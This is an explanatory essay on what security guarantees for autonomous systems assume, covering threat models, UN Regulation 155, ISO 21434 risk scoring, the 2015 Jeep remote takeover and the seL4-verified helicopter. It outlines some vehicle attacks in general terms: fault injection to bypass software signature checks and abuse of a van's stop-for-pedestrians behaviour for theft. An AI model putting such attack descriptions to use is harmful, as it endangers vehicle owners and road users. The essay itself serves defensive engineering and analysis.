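# Securing autonomous systems in unpredictable environments: what assumed threat models can and cannot guarantee

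## What a security guarantee assumes, and why open environments make it hard to give

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task with little or no human intervention. Examples include driverless taxis, delivery drones, warehouse robots, and software agents that read a person's email and act on it. A human operator doing the same work uses a great deal of unwritten knowledge, such as that a child may follow a ball into the road. Designers who remove the operator must supply that knowledge another way or accept that the system will lack it.

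Many of these systems work in open environments, such as public roads and the internet, where nobody can list in advance all the objects, people and events that may be present. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss et al., 2020), the report of a series of American research workshops, describes such environments as lacking clear boundaries, liable to change abruptly and possibly containing adversaries. In a fenced factory cell, by contrast, the engineers know what is inside because they put it there.

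Engineers distinguish dependability, a system's ability to cope with bugs, worn parts and unforeseen conditions, from security, its ability to cope with people who mean to disrupt it. Work on security starts from a threat model, the stated assumptions about who may attack a system, what they want, what they know and what they can do. The designers of a payment system might assume, for example, that a thief can read everything sent over the network but cannot access the bank's own machines. Designers also make situation assumptions, which are beliefs about the conditions the system will meet with or without an attacker, such as painted lanes on the road or a dry floor. They write down some of these and never think of others. For automated vehicles, the written assumptions are called the operational design domain, which covers the roads, weather, speeds and places in which the vehicle should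 be able to work.

A security guarantee is a claim that a property holds whenever the listed assumptions hold. Securing autonomous systems in open environments is difficult because it is hard to ensure that those assumptions hold.

### The form of a guarantee

Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that deals with what a system is for, has a clean account of how such claims work. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, keep three kinds of description apart. A requirement (R) states what the customer wants to be true in the world. A specification (S) states how the machine, meaning the computer and its program, should behave at the point where it touches the world. Environment properties (E) are facts about the world that hold whatever the machine does. The designer's job, given R and E, is to find an S such that

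E, S ⊢ R

In words, the requirement follows by deduction from the specification together with the facts about the environment.

Their worked example is a turnstile at a zoo entrance. The customer wants nobody to enter without paying, so the number of entries must never exceed the number of coins. Requiring coins and entries to alternate strictly would inconvenience a teacher who pays for a whole class at once. The computer can detect a coin and a push on the barrier, and it can send signals to lock and unlock the barrier. It cannot detect an entry or make anybody insert a coin, so the program can enforce the requirement only by preventing pushes.

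To get from pushes to entries, Jackson and Zave rely on the turnstile itself. A visitor cannot enter without first pushing, and the next visitor cannot push until the last one has entered, so entries never exceed pushes. Nobody can push a locked barrier, provided the lock and unlock signals have alternated properly. Hydraulic damping puts at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry that follows, and at least another 10 before the next push. The program therefore has up to 760 milliseconds to lock the barrier once the pushes have used up the coins. If it always does so, then at all times

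entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins

The left-hand inequality is a fact about metal and oil. The program is responsible only for the right-hand one.

Observation could refute any of these facts, as Jackson and Zave point out. If somebody saw two pushes in a row with no entry between them, the description of the turnstile would be false. They had no attacker in mind, but an attacker could also make these facts false. A teenager could vault the barrier and enter without pushing, or someone could insert a metal disc that trips the coin sensor. In both cases the program meets its specification and the deduction remains valid, but the zoo loses the entry fee. Zave, describing a later paper with Jackson, calls the environment "the only thing" that matters for requirements.

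A security guarantee has the same form with one more entry on the left. Writing T for the threat model and P for the property that the designers want to secure,

T, E, S ⊢ P

P can fail even if the program is flawless, because T and E describe people and places outside the designers' control. In *On human-centred security*, Beggs, Tucker and Wang (2025) likewise argue that security in general depends on what a system does in human situations, foreseen or unforeseen, so showing that a system meets its specification does not establish that it is secure.

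### Suri's statement of the problem

One British research project studied the gap between that formula and the real world. TAS-S, the security arm of the UK's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme, ran at Lancaster and Cranfield universities from 2020 to 2024, and the computer scientist Neeraj Suri led it until March 2024. In *TAS-S video*, a recorded introduction to the project, Suri explains that engineers can assert a specific property, such as the confidentiality of data or the availability of a service, given a model of the system and assumptions about what can go wrong. They then hope that the real deployment conforms to both.

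A security guarantee assumes that the list of things that can go wrong is complete and correct, that the model of the system, its mission and its surroundings is too, and that everyone involved, including attackers, behaves as modelled. Suri argues that none of these assumptions holds for an autonomous system in an open environment. Engineers have incomplete models and incomplete information from the sensors. The attacker "doesn't care one bit" about the designers' assumptions, and no ethics or law holds him to them. Suri concludes that security works very well in structured environments, where engineers know the model and the assumptions, but that autonomous systems are far from structured.

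He adds that the more openly designers state their assumptions, the more easily an attacker can abuse them. He is partly right, since a list of assumptions also shows an attacker what to break. But an operator who has never seen the list cannot tell when the guarantee no longer holds, and an attacker with a robot to experiment on can discover much of the list by trial and error. Topcu and colleagues favor disclosure. They write that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, which includes the threat model, so its makers should state explicitly what it does and does not guarantee. Lawmakers have taken a similar approach to cars, requiring manufacturers to document the threats they considered.

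Suri narrows his claim considerably by conceding that it would be "silly" to pretend nobody knows how to solve these problems. Engineers do know how to build very specific and very expensive solutions for very specific missions, he says, whether commercial or military. Sifakis (2018) describes some of the expense in *System Design in the Era of IoT*, a paper on autonomous systems in networks of connected devices. Rigorous design for critical systems works only for small ones, of some hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and multiplying a system's reliability by some factor may raise its development cost exponentially. Regulators also certify an aircraft on the assumption that nobody will modify it afterwards, including its hardware components. To keep that assumption true, Sifakis reports, aircraft makers buy and store enough microprocessors at the outset for an estimated 50 years of production.

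The open problem is generality and cost. The TAS-S project set out to go beyond single missions. Its final report (TAS-S, 2024) describes the objective as "predictable, scalable and composable" security in uncontrolled and dynamic environments, where composable means that secure parts should add up to a secure whole. The report counts 62 publications. The results include a way to navigate by camera without satellite signals, a way for drones in a swarm to derive encryption keys from the physics of their own flight, and attack-detection techniques that the researchers tried out on a runway landing system. Most of these address one kind of vehicle or one kind of signal. The project also reports a comprehensive formal specification of the changing environment, which is closer to the original ambition, but somebody still has to check that model against the places where the system will work.

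### A robot, a wall and a shelf

A small example shows that a guarantee can depend heavily on an assumption nobody would think to state. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022), a survey of open problems from the same UK programme, takes the example from earlier work by Shahar Maoz and Jan Oliver Ringert. A warehouse robot's specification requires that it never hit a wall. The engineers give this specification to a synthesis tool rather than writing the control program themselves. The tool searches for a controller that meets the specification under every behaviour of the environment that the specification allows.

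The tool reports that no such controller exists. Nothing in the description rules out moving walls, so one of the behaviours it must allow for is a wall that slides across the floor and strikes the robot, and no steering can prevent that. The engineers then add one line, "walls do not move", and the search has a solution. In symbols, the tool looks for a controller C such that, for every behaviour e of the environment,

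A(e) → Safe(C, e)

where A(e) means that the assumptions hold in e, and Safe(C, e) that the robot under C never hits a wall. With A empty there is no such C. With stationary walls there is one.

Suppose the map records the shelving as walls, and a worker pushes a wheeled shelf into the aisle as the robot comes past. The proof is still valid, but it covers only warehouses whose walls don't move, so it no longer guarantees anything about this one. The robot may well miss the shelf anyway if it is slow or has a good bumper sensor, but the proof gives no reason to expect that. An implication is true whenever its first half is false, so a controller that drives at full speed into a shelf that has moved still satisfies the formula, and nothing in the formula makes the synthesis tool choose a gentler one.

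Designers can add a requirement for when the map is wrong. It usually calls for a safe stop, the state an automated vehicle enters when it cannot continue safely. Standards call this state a minimal risk condition, and in most designs it means standing still. A safe stop also depends on assumptions, namely that the sensor detects the shelf in time, the brakes grip, and the robot halts in a tolerable place.

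Designers cannot avoid this problem by assuming as little as possible. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe an automated vehicle trying to cross a market square where people walk freely across the road. The safest course is to wait until the way ahead is completely clear, but on a busy day that might mean waiting until the market closes. A vehicle that creeps forward makes progress, but it relies on pedestrians to make room. The same difficulty arises with the UK Highway Code's rule that drivers should not pull out in a way that makes another driver slow down. Whether a manoeuvre has that effect depends on the other driver, so designers have to assume something about how other people drive. When somebody drives differently, the whole system may no longer be safe. According to the survey, most automated driving systems under consideration for deployment depend on a carefully defined operational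 design domain, since engineers could hardly specify correct behaviour without one.

Missing assumptions can also make a sound design look faulty. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a case in which engineers checked the specification of an infusion pump, a device that feeds drugs into a patient. Because the specification left out relevant facts, the check reported a fault that did not exist, and the engineers had to replace the specification with a "much more complex" one. People fill such gaps with common sense, but an automated analysis cannot, and nobody has a method for finding them all.

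### A bound on the chance of failure

Elementary probability shows how much a proof can contribute. Let F be the event that the system fails on a given mission, and A the event that all the assumptions hold on that mission. Then

P(F) = P(F | A) · P(A) + P(F | not A) · P(not A) ≤ P(F | A) + P(not A)

The chance of failure is at most the chance of failure when the assumptions hold, plus the chance that they do not hold.

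If a proof is perfect, so that P(F | A) is zero, but something breaks its assumptions in 1 mission in 1,000, the formula bounds the chance of failure at 1 in 1,000. Further work on the proof will not lower that bound. A company whose robots run 10,000 missions a day should expect the proof not to cover about ten of them. Sifakis writes that current standards require an aircraft to fail only about once in a billion hours. If each mission lasts an hour, a bound of 1 in 1,000 is a million times higher than that rate.

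The true failure rate may be well below the bound. If the robot copes with nine out of ten broken assumptions, it fails on 1 trip in 10,000, but the evidence for "nine out of ten" must come from outside the proof. The formula can also help a team decide what to improve. A team that has already reduced P(F | A) to one in a million gains almost nothing by halving it while the assumptions still break on 1 trip in 1,000.

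This reasoning requires an estimate of P(not A) from past records, which is reasonable for wear, weather and careless colleagues but not for an attacker. The warehouse operator who finds 100 displaced shelves in the logs of 100,000 trips can expect about the same rate next year if little changes. But a thief who learns that a displaced shelf makes the robot halt in a blind corner will displace one on every trip whose cargo he wants. On those trips the chance of a broken assumption is close to 1, whatever the past rate. He also raises the other factor, P(F | not A), because he chooses a breakage that does damage, whereas accidental ones are haphazard and often harmless. If a whole fleet runs the same software, his trick works on every robot in it.

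A security guarantee depends heavily on whether the attacker learns. Defenders can count a fixed attacker's attempts and plan for them, because the attack stays the same whatever they do. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack to suit it, so a record of few attacks may mean only that nobody has yet found the effort worthwhile. Defenders can still reason about how much effort an attack takes. Moving a shelf, for example, requires somebody inside the building, and a locked door with a camera over it puts most people off. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the attacker's motives as well as the effort required, so its conclusion changes if the cargo becomes more valuable or the attack becomes easier.

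Security researchers value proofs because a proof covers every action the threat model allows an attacker, however clever or rare. As long as the model's assumptions hold, a defender does not need to know how often each action occurs or guess which one the attacker will choose.

### Proof, simulation and field evidence

Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, use the philosophy of science to examine how anyone can know whether the assumptions hold. Deductive statements follow with certainty from axioms, but deduction alone yields no new facts about the world because its conclusions are already present in the premises. Inductive statements generalise from observation, and a new observation can always overturn them. However many white swans people have seen, the next one could be black. People can find out how well a mathematical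 model fits reality only by observing.

The economist Milton Friedman gives an example from physics. Newton's laws predict that a body falling in a vacuum covers a distance of gt²/2 in time t, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. There is no vacuum at the earth's surface, yet the formula works well for a brick, though badly for a feather. The derivation is the same in both cases, so one has to drop both objects to learn which of them the vacuum assumption suits. How reasonable the assumption sounded beforehand is a poor guide.

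The cryptographer Hugo Krawczyk, quoted by Herley and van Oorschot, argues that there can be no empirical evidence that a design is secure, because no measurement or simulation can show that attacks on a cryptographic scheme are infeasible. In his view, only reasoning in a formal model can do that. He is right about the limits of testing, since a thousand failed attacks do not rule out a successful one tomorrow. But his argument does not show that the model matches the real world, and the history of the field suggests that this match deserves more attention than it gets. In 1989 Marvin Schaefer, writing about trusted systems, warned that too much faith in formal methods without rigorous additional testing might produce only a false sense of security. Studies of email encryption and browser warnings later found that ordinary users did not understand these tools as easily as the designers had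 believed, a result nobody could have derived from the mathematics of encryption.

Proof is one of three kinds of evidence available for an autonomous system, which support different claims. A proof shows that a property holds in every case the model allows, but not that the model is accurate. Engineers have even produced such proofs for helicopter software.

Simulation shows what happens in the cases that engineers run in a computer model of the world. It is cheap, and it lets them rehearse a collision ten thousand times without hurting anyone. Its two weaknesses are the fidelity gap and the coverage gap. The fidelity gap is the difference between how the simulator and the world behave in the same situation. The coverage gap is the difference between the situations and opponents that were tested and those the system later meets. In the warehouse, a simulated shelf that rolls more slowly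 than the real one is an example of the fidelity gap, and a test programme in which no shelf ever moves is an example of the coverage gap. Engineers can narrow the fidelity gap by comparing simulated runs with real ones. The coverage gap is harder to measure because nobody has a list of the situations and opponents that the tests left out.

Field evidence comes from observing the real system in use, so it has no simulator fidelity gap, and it can reveal a false assumption that nobody had written down. However, demonstrating a lower failure rate requires more failure-free operation. If a robot completes 3,000 independent trips without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000 trips. Supporting the aircraft figure of one failure in a billion hours in the same way would take about three billion hours without a failure. The calculation also assumes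 that future trips will resemble past ones, but an adaptive attacker deliberately makes them different.

In security, even good evidence goes out of date quickly. Herley and van Oorschot remark that the atomic structure of the elements has changed less in ten million years than computer systems and their adversaries have in ten. Topcu and colleagues want assurance arguments that continually adapt as the context changes, and Sifakis assumes that designers of autonomous systems cannot guarantee the essential properties at design time and must ensure them partly through adaptation in use. In the warehouse, adaptation could be as simple as fitting each shelf with a sensor and having the robots slow down whenever one detects movement. This would help expose a broken assumption about the shelves, but an attacker could try to fool the sensors, and the sensors would miss hazards nobody had anticipated,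 such as a pallet left in the aisle.

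## How carmakers must list threats and situations before a vehicle is sold

In July 2015 two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, took over a Jeep Cherokee through its cellular connection while a journalist was driving it. They could affect the brakes, steering, throttle and ignition, according to *ODI Resume* (2016), the closing report of an inquiry by NHTSA, the US road safety agency. According to the CERT Coordination Center's public warning, *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015), they also disabled the transmission, and the driver had to stop and restart the car to get it working again.

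The takeover violated the assumption that no outsider can send messages on a car's internal network. A car contains dozens of small computers that exchange messages over this network. In cars of that period, the ones running the brakes and engine generally obeyed any correctly formed message without checking who had sent it. That design is reasonable if outsiders cannot reach the network, but the Jeep's radio had both a phone connection and a path to the internal network. FCA US (2015), the American arm of Fiat Chrysler, told the regulator that a port on the radio had unintentionally stayed open, so the radio accepted commands from unauthenticated senders. In the notation T, E, S ⊢ P, the false assumption was one of the facts in E.

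Evidence against the assumption already existed. Researchers had published a method for taking over a car remotely in 2011, and FCA had known of a potential vulnerability since January 2014, when an outside firm found it in a penetration test, a trial attack meant to expose weaknesses. FCA introduced a fix for new cars in July 2014, but owners of cars already on the road got no software fix until 16 July 2015, five days before the magazine article appeared. On 23 July the phone carrier, Sprint, blocked the port across its network, and FCA recalled about 1.4 million vehicles at NHTSA's request.

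FCA US maintained in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017) that exploiting the flaw had required extensive technical knowledge, physical access to a vehicle and a long time to write the code. This offers limited reassurance, because an attacker can buy a Jeep, take as long as needed to write the code, and then use it on other people's cars. NHTSA confirmed no hacking in the 30 complaints and field reports it reviewed, 26 of which dated from after the article, but this is weak evidence about what would have happened if the port had stayed open.

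The CERT Coordination Center advised carmakers to isolate safety-critical systems from the radio and the phone link, and to use threat models that include remote connections and skilled, possibly well-funded attackers. In much of the world, carmakers must now write down such a threat model and show it to an official before they can sell a car.

### What Regulation 155 requires

The rule is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles. By 2023, 58 countries and other parties applied the regulation, according to *UN R155* (2023), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The United States is not among them because American law lets carmakers certify their own cars.

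A carmaker needs a certificate for the company and an approval for each type of vehicle. To get the certificate, it must show that it has processes for finding, rating and treating risks, for testing, and for monitoring attacks. These processes must cover development, production and the years until the last vehicle of the type leaves the road. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can withdraw it earlier.

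To get a vehicle approved, the maker must identify the critical elements of the design, carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, add proportionate protections and test them. The assessment must cover how the parts interact with one another and with external systems. The authority must refuse approval unless the maker has considered every threat in Annex 5, a list of 30 numbered threats and weaknesses with more than 60 examples. The examples range from dishonest staff at the maker's data centre to fake messages from other vehicles, infected USB sticks, stolen encryption keys and a magnet held against a gearbox sensor. The annex pairs most entries with a protection that the maker must adopt where relevant, or replace with another if it is unsuitable or insufficient.

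Nobody can exhaustively assess an open environment. Bannour, Cassou-Mounat and colleagues ran into this problem in *Cybersecurity Objectives for Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, while setting security objectives for automated road transport in a French research project. For the control centres that would exchange data with the vehicles, their threat table lists "All possible IT threats", with a comment that describing every internet attack there was clearly impossible. Regulation 155 similarly requires a maker to consider "any other relevant risk" besides the listed ones. An official can easily check that a maker has covered the list, but has much less evidence for judging whether it has considered every other relevant risk.

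The maker's own ratings also influence what the authority tests. Under the regulation, the authority must test a sample of the protections on a real vehicle, focusing mainly on risks the maker rated high. If the maker underrates a risk, the authority is therefore less likely to catch the mistake.

### From a list of assets to a decision

The regulation does not prescribe how to rate a risk. Many makers use ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard from 2021, whose method is called threat analysis and risk assessment. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) describes the steps and scores several attacks. The example here applies one of those attacks to an invented speed-limited van. A control unit in the van checks that new software comes from the manufacturer before running it. The analysts proceed as follows.

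1. They list the assets, meaning the things whose loss or alteration could do harm. Here the asset is the unit's decision to accept or reject a piece of software.
2. They describe damage scenarios and rate the impact of each on safety, money, operation and privacy, from negligible to severe. Here the van loses its speed limiter and later hits another car harder than it otherwise would. Suppose that the analysts expect serious but survivable injuries and rate the impact as major.
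3. They describe threat scenarios, which are the ways in which somebody could compromise the asset. Here somebody gets the unit to accept software that the manufacturer never approved.
4. They trace the attack paths, step by step. On one path the attacker uses an electromagnetic pulse to make the chip skip its check. On another he steals the manufacturer's signing key.
5. They rate how feasible each path is, from very low to high. If several paths lead to the same threat scenario, they can take the rating of the easiest.
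6. They combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5. Severe impact with high feasibility gives 5, as *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) sets out. In a worked example in *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020), major impact with high feasibility gives 4, and moderate impact with medium feasibility gives 2.
7. They decide on a treatment. The company can avoid the risk by dropping the feature, reduce it with a protection, share it with somebody else, or retain it. If it retains a risk because of some assumption, it records the reasoning as a claim, which it may go on to monitor.

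The fifth step requires the most guesswork. The standard offers three rating methods as examples. In the most detailed one, analysts score five things an attacker needs, with more points for a harder attack. Elapsed time scores 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 4 for up to a month, 17 for up to six months and 19 beyond that. Expertise ranges from 0 for a layman to 8 for several experts, and knowledge of the product from 0 for public to 11 for strictly confidential. Opportunity ranges from 0 for unlimited access to 10 for difficult access, and equipment from 0 for standard tools to 9 for several custom-built ones. The attack's feasibility is rated high for a total of 13 or less, medium for 14 to 19, low for 20 to 24, and very low for 25 or more.

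Breier and Hou scored the electromagnetic pulse attack for a unit with no special protection against it. They estimated the points from published attacks on car components. The last row adds the risk value for a major impact.

| | Owner who must discover the method | Owner who copies a published method | Workshop that copies it | Stranger who copies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
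| Expertise | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opportunity | 0 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Equipment | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 27 | 11 | 15 | 21 |
| Feasibility | Very low | High | Medium | Low |
| Risk value | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose the manufacturer retains risks of 1 and 2 and reduces anything higher. If the analysts assume the attacker must work out the method himself, the risk is 1 and the van goes on sale as designed. If they assume somebody has already published the method, an owner needs a week instead of several months. The time score then falls from 17 to 1, the risk rises to 4, and the manufacturer has to add a protection to the same van.

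The assumption about access matters nearly as much. Analysts who assume the attacker is a stranger with a few minutes beside a parked van would rate the risk at 2 and leave the design unchanged, even if the attack method has been published. An owner who wants to drive faster has unlimited time. Breier and Hou note that analysts easily overlook owners because the standard rates harm to road users. But when an owner removes a speed limiter, other road users bear much of the risk.

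The standard's two simpler methods do not detect any of this. One looks only at how the attacker reaches the target, and rates attacks over a network as high and attacks that require physical contact as very low. The other borrows a formula from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a widely used scale for software flaws:

E = 8.22 · V · C · P · U

V depends on how the attacker reaches the target, C on the complexity of the attack, P on the access rights it requires, and U on whether a user must act. For physical attacks V is 0.20, and the other three multiply to at most 0.556, so E cannot exceed 0.91. The standard classes any E up to 1.05 as very low. The van's risk is always 1 by either method, even if the chip has no defence.

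The Jeep predates the standard, but under the reach-based method, a team that believed an attacker had to be in the car would have rated the takeover "very low", the bottom of the scale, while a team that knew about the phone link and the open port would have rated it "high", the top.

Breier and Hou propose that analysts rate hardware attacks as if the attacker were copying a known method, and give a chip no credit for resisting an attack until there is evidence that it does. They concede that testing every control unit against every physical attack would cost too much, so they would require test results mainly where success on one unit would open up many others or defeat a check that other protections depend on. This seems a sensible place to spend the money, although analysts must still judge which attackers are credible.

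### Situations without an attacker

A car can also do harm when nobody has attacked it and no part has broken. The 2022 standard ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality*, covers such cases, including when low sun dazzles a camera or a driver misunderstands what a feature does. It has engineers sort scenarios into four groups by whether they know about the scenario and whether the car behaves safely in it.

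For a car that brakes automatically when it detects an obstacle, a pedestrian crossing in daylight is a known safe scenario if the car has passed tests of it. A steel plate on a bridge that the radar mistakes for an obstacle is a known unsafe scenario. Engineers can improve the radar software or restrict the operational design domain so that the feature does not work on such bridges. Unknown safe scenarios are ones nobody has listed but the car would handle properly. Unknown unsafe scenarios cause the most trouble because engineers have to find them before they can fix them. Engineers search for them by driving on roads and running simulations, and stop when they judge the remaining risk acceptable. Approval rules for automated driving also accept road driving and simulations as evidence.

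That judgement depends partly on how often a scenario occurs. As with the displaced shelf in the warehouse, once somebody creates a scenario on purpose, its past frequency no longer predicts how often it will occur.

A person who exploits a vehicle's normal behaviour can fall outside both the security and the safety analysis, even when both are done properly. For example, if an automated delivery van stops whenever someone stands in front of it, a thief can stand there while a friend empties the back. The security team works to Regulation 155, which defines cyber security as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components. Nobody has interfered with any component, and the sensors correctly detect a person in the road. The safety team works to ISO 21448, which excludes security attacks and deliberate abuse of a feature from its scope. That team treats a pedestrian in front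 of the van as a known scenario in which stopping is the safe response.

Neither text prevents a team from considering an attacker who deliberately creates conditions the car handles badly. The regulation's "any other relevant risk" is broad enough to cover this, and Annex 5 mentions interference with sensors, which could include stickers that make a camera misread a traffic sign. The difficulty is that the security team asks how somebody could compromise an electronic asset, while the safety team asks which ordinary conditions the car handles badly. A useful third exercise would be to take every scenario in the safety team's files, including those marked safe, and ask who might gain by creating it.

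### What a list catches and how it ages

Lists help engineers catch mistakes that people have made before. Annex 5 includes "superfluous internet ports left open" and ways around the separation between networks, which cover much of what went wrong with the Jeep, as well as debug ports left over from development. Breier and Hou examined ten published attacks on car components and found that seven used a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism, while only four targeted a cryptographic computation. An engineer working through the annex would therefore look in many of the right places. He might still miss the Jeep's open port, because FCA left it open unintentionally and learned of it only from a trial attack.

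The scores go out of date sooner than the list. Vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade, and in that time researchers publish methods and tools get cheaper. Breier and Hou put the cost of equipment for disturbing a chip's voltage at tens of dollars, and for producing electromagnetic pulses at a few hundred. They still score such tools as specialised, at 4 points. If analysts came to regard them as standard, the stranger in the table would drop from 21 points to 17 and the feasibility of his attack would rise from low to medium, which would raise the risk from 2 to 3 and change the decision.

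Analysts also disagree about the scores when they first assign them. Breier and Hou cite an industry study which found that the points method gives inconsistent and often unrealistic results, and that analysts interpret "opportunity" very differently. Threat models can also be too pessimistic. Marchiori, Brighente and Conti (2024) complain in *Crash Course* that much research on attacking driving software assumes access to its inner workings that a real attacker would be unlikely to have.

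May-Chahal, Deville and other colleagues of Suri's on the TAS-S project object to the lists themselves. In *Towards human centred threat assessment*, they argue that an assessment built around a technology and a static user can miss risks that arise as people and their surroundings change. They report evidence that the way users adapt to autonomous systems can compromise safety and security. They add that people's behaviour around such systems depends heavily on experience, which the public mostly lacks, and that organisations find it harder to adapt when their departments don't share knowledge.

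Annex 5 supports the objection from May-Chahal and colleagues in one respect. Its entry on unintended human actions gives two examples: a victim tricked into enabling an attack and a person who fails to follow a security procedure. It has no entry for a driver who stops watching the road after six uneventful months, or for pedestrians who learn that automated cars always give way. ISO 21448 covers some of this by having engineers consider foreseeable misuse, but they have to foresee it before the public has had much practice with the system. The objection would be stronger with data on how often adaptation leads to a security failure. May-Chahal and colleagues give none on the research poster where they set it out, and they call for more research.

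Defenders of the rules can reply that the first list need not be complete, because makers have a legal duty to correct it after sale. Makers must keep the risk assessment current, monitor vehicles after registration and deal with new threats "within a reasonable timeframe". They must also report to the authority at least once a year on new attacks and on whether their protections still work. Governments revise the annex too. In June 2023 they voted 35 to 0 to improve its explanations and examples of faked messages, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

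This is a good answer to the problem of ageing scores. When somebody publishes an attack, the maker has to reconsider the rating, and the response can be fast. In the Jeep case, Sprint's nationwide block took effect within two days of the article. Software fixes took longer, because FCA posted USB drives to owners or asked them to visit a dealer. FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2016) lists 537,305 vehicles, or 38 per cent, as remedied in the first quarterly figures, from October 2015. The share was 80 per cent by July 2016 and almost 99 per cent a year later, according to FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017). Cars that download updates over the air can be fixed faster, but the update channel is also a target and has its own entries in Annex 5. Updates also cannot give a van that is already on the road a more resistant chip.

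Monitoring is a weaker answer to the Lancaster objection. The regulation requires makers to detect cyber threats and attacks from vehicle data and logs. When a thief halts a delivery van by standing in front of it, the log shows that the van detected a person and stopped correctly. The maker would have to learn of the theft from the customer or the police, and then recognise it as a problem with the design. The regulation also doesn't specify how long "a reasonable timeframe" is. FCA took 18 months after the trial attack to produce a fix for cars already sold, and a company could try to argue that even this was reasonable.

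### The rules in 2025 and 2026

The European Union has required newly registered cars, vans, lorries and buses to comply with Regulation 155 since July 2024. The version in force since January 2025 also covers motorcycles, but the EU will apply it to new motorcycle types only from December 2027 and to existing types from June 2029. These dates come from *Cross-Boundary Vulnerability Management for SDVs* (Medam, 2026), a study of what happens when a product connected to a car has a flaw.

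Such products include chargers, phone apps, dashcams and trackers. Many of them may fall under a different EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, which exempts vehicles approved under their own rules. Since 11 September 2026, makers of products under the Act have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that somebody is actively exploiting a flaw, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Medam found no provision requiring them to tell a carmaker. The carmaker must look for threats to its vehicles, but it may not know that a customer has fitted the device. Of the 75 products Medam classified, 26 could read from or act on a vehicle and came from outside companies with no place in any carmaker's risk assessment.

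Medam also traced how news of a flaw would have travelled in seven past cases. One concerned the MiCODUS MV720, a GPS tracker that can cut off a car's fuel by remote command. In July 2022 the US cybersecurity agency warned that the device had a built-in master password, among other flaws. Researchers had been trying to reach the manufacturer since September 2021. The carmaker's assessment may be sound for the car as it left the factory, but it does not cover a tracker added later. Medam also leaves open an alternative reading of the EU texts, under which 22 aftermarket devices among the 75 classified products would fall outside both the Act and compulsory approval under Regulation 155.

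Governments are still deciding which attachments a carmaker has to assess. A proposal before a UN working party in May 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would exempt ordinary domestic, business or industrial equipment that connects to a vehicle only for power, if the equipment is unmodified and meets local security rules. The exemption assumes that a power lead carries only power. The carmaker would have to name the exempted equipment in its application, which would at least put that assumption on record.

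There is little public evidence on whether the rules have made cars harder to attack. *Security Analysis of LTE Connectivity in Connected Cars* (2025) tested a Tesla's mobile connection and found that the car would attach to an untrusted network and exposed an identifier it should have protected, and that a fake base station could block its services. The paper matched these weaknesses to threats and protections already in Annex 5, but that matching is not an authority's finding, and a case study of one maker cannot show how other carmakers are doing. The yearly reports that carmakers send to approval authorities would be better evidence, since they cover new attacks and whether the protections still work, but the regulation does not require anyone to publish them.

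## A helicopter with mathematically verified software

The Jeep's radio could reach its brakes because nothing in the car enforced a boundary between them. High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, used mathematical proof to establish such boundaries. It rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including a hobby quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

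In 2013, a team of professional attackers got far enough into the helicopter's original software to be able to crash it or send it wherever they liked. In February 2017, the helicopter flew a routine mission around the hills near Mesa, Arizona, while malicious software attacked its mission computer from the camera and a USB stick. The safety pilot did not touch the controls. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that the attack compromised some subsystems but did not affect the safe operation of the aircraft. This improvement is probably the strongest case yet for predictable security in an autonomous vehicle.

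### The kernel and its partitions

A kernel is the innermost part of an operating system. It has full control of the processor and sets which memory each program may use, so a flaw in it can undo every other protection. seL4, the kernel at the centre of HACMS, is a microkernel, which means its designers moved everything they could, such as device drivers and file systems, into ordinary programs outside it. As a result, it has only about 10,000 lines of C code.

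seL4 controls access through capabilities. A capability combines a reference to something, such as a block of memory or a message channel, with the right to use it in certain ways. The kernel stores the capabilities itself, so a program cannot forge one. Designers use them to divide a computer into partitions, each with its own memory. Separation means that a program in one partition can affect or observe another only through channels the designers have declared.

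The helicopter has a flight computer, which reads the sensors and moves the controls, and a mission computer, which communicates with the ground station and manages the camera. The original mission software was a single program of about 87,000 lines running on Linux. Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), the project's final report, describes how Boeing's engineers divided it. They rewrote the part that handles flight commands in Ivory, a programming language that rules out many common memory errors. They left most of the camera software as it was, on Linux, inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own partition. An attacker who takes over that Linux system controls only that partition. To influence the flight, the attacker must send data through a declared channel, and the software at the other end can check it.

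### From the specification down to the code

The proof links several descriptions of the kernel. The most abstract is a specification of what each operation does. Below it come a more detailed specification of how the kernel does it, the C code, and the binary code that the processor runs. At each step, researchers proved that the lower description refines the upper one, meaning that it can do only what the upper one allows, and a computer checked the proof. If M_A is a machine running the abstract specification, M_C a machine running the C code, and u any user program, then

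behaviours(M_C, u) ⊆ behaviours(M_A, u)

Klein and colleagues illustrate this with the scheduler, which decides what runs next. In simplified form, its specification allows the kernel to pick any ready task or sit idle. The C code for this spans hundreds of lines in several functions, and the proof shows that it always ends in one of the permitted choices. The proof guarantees nothing more. A scheduler that picked the same ready task forever would also satisfy this simplified specification.

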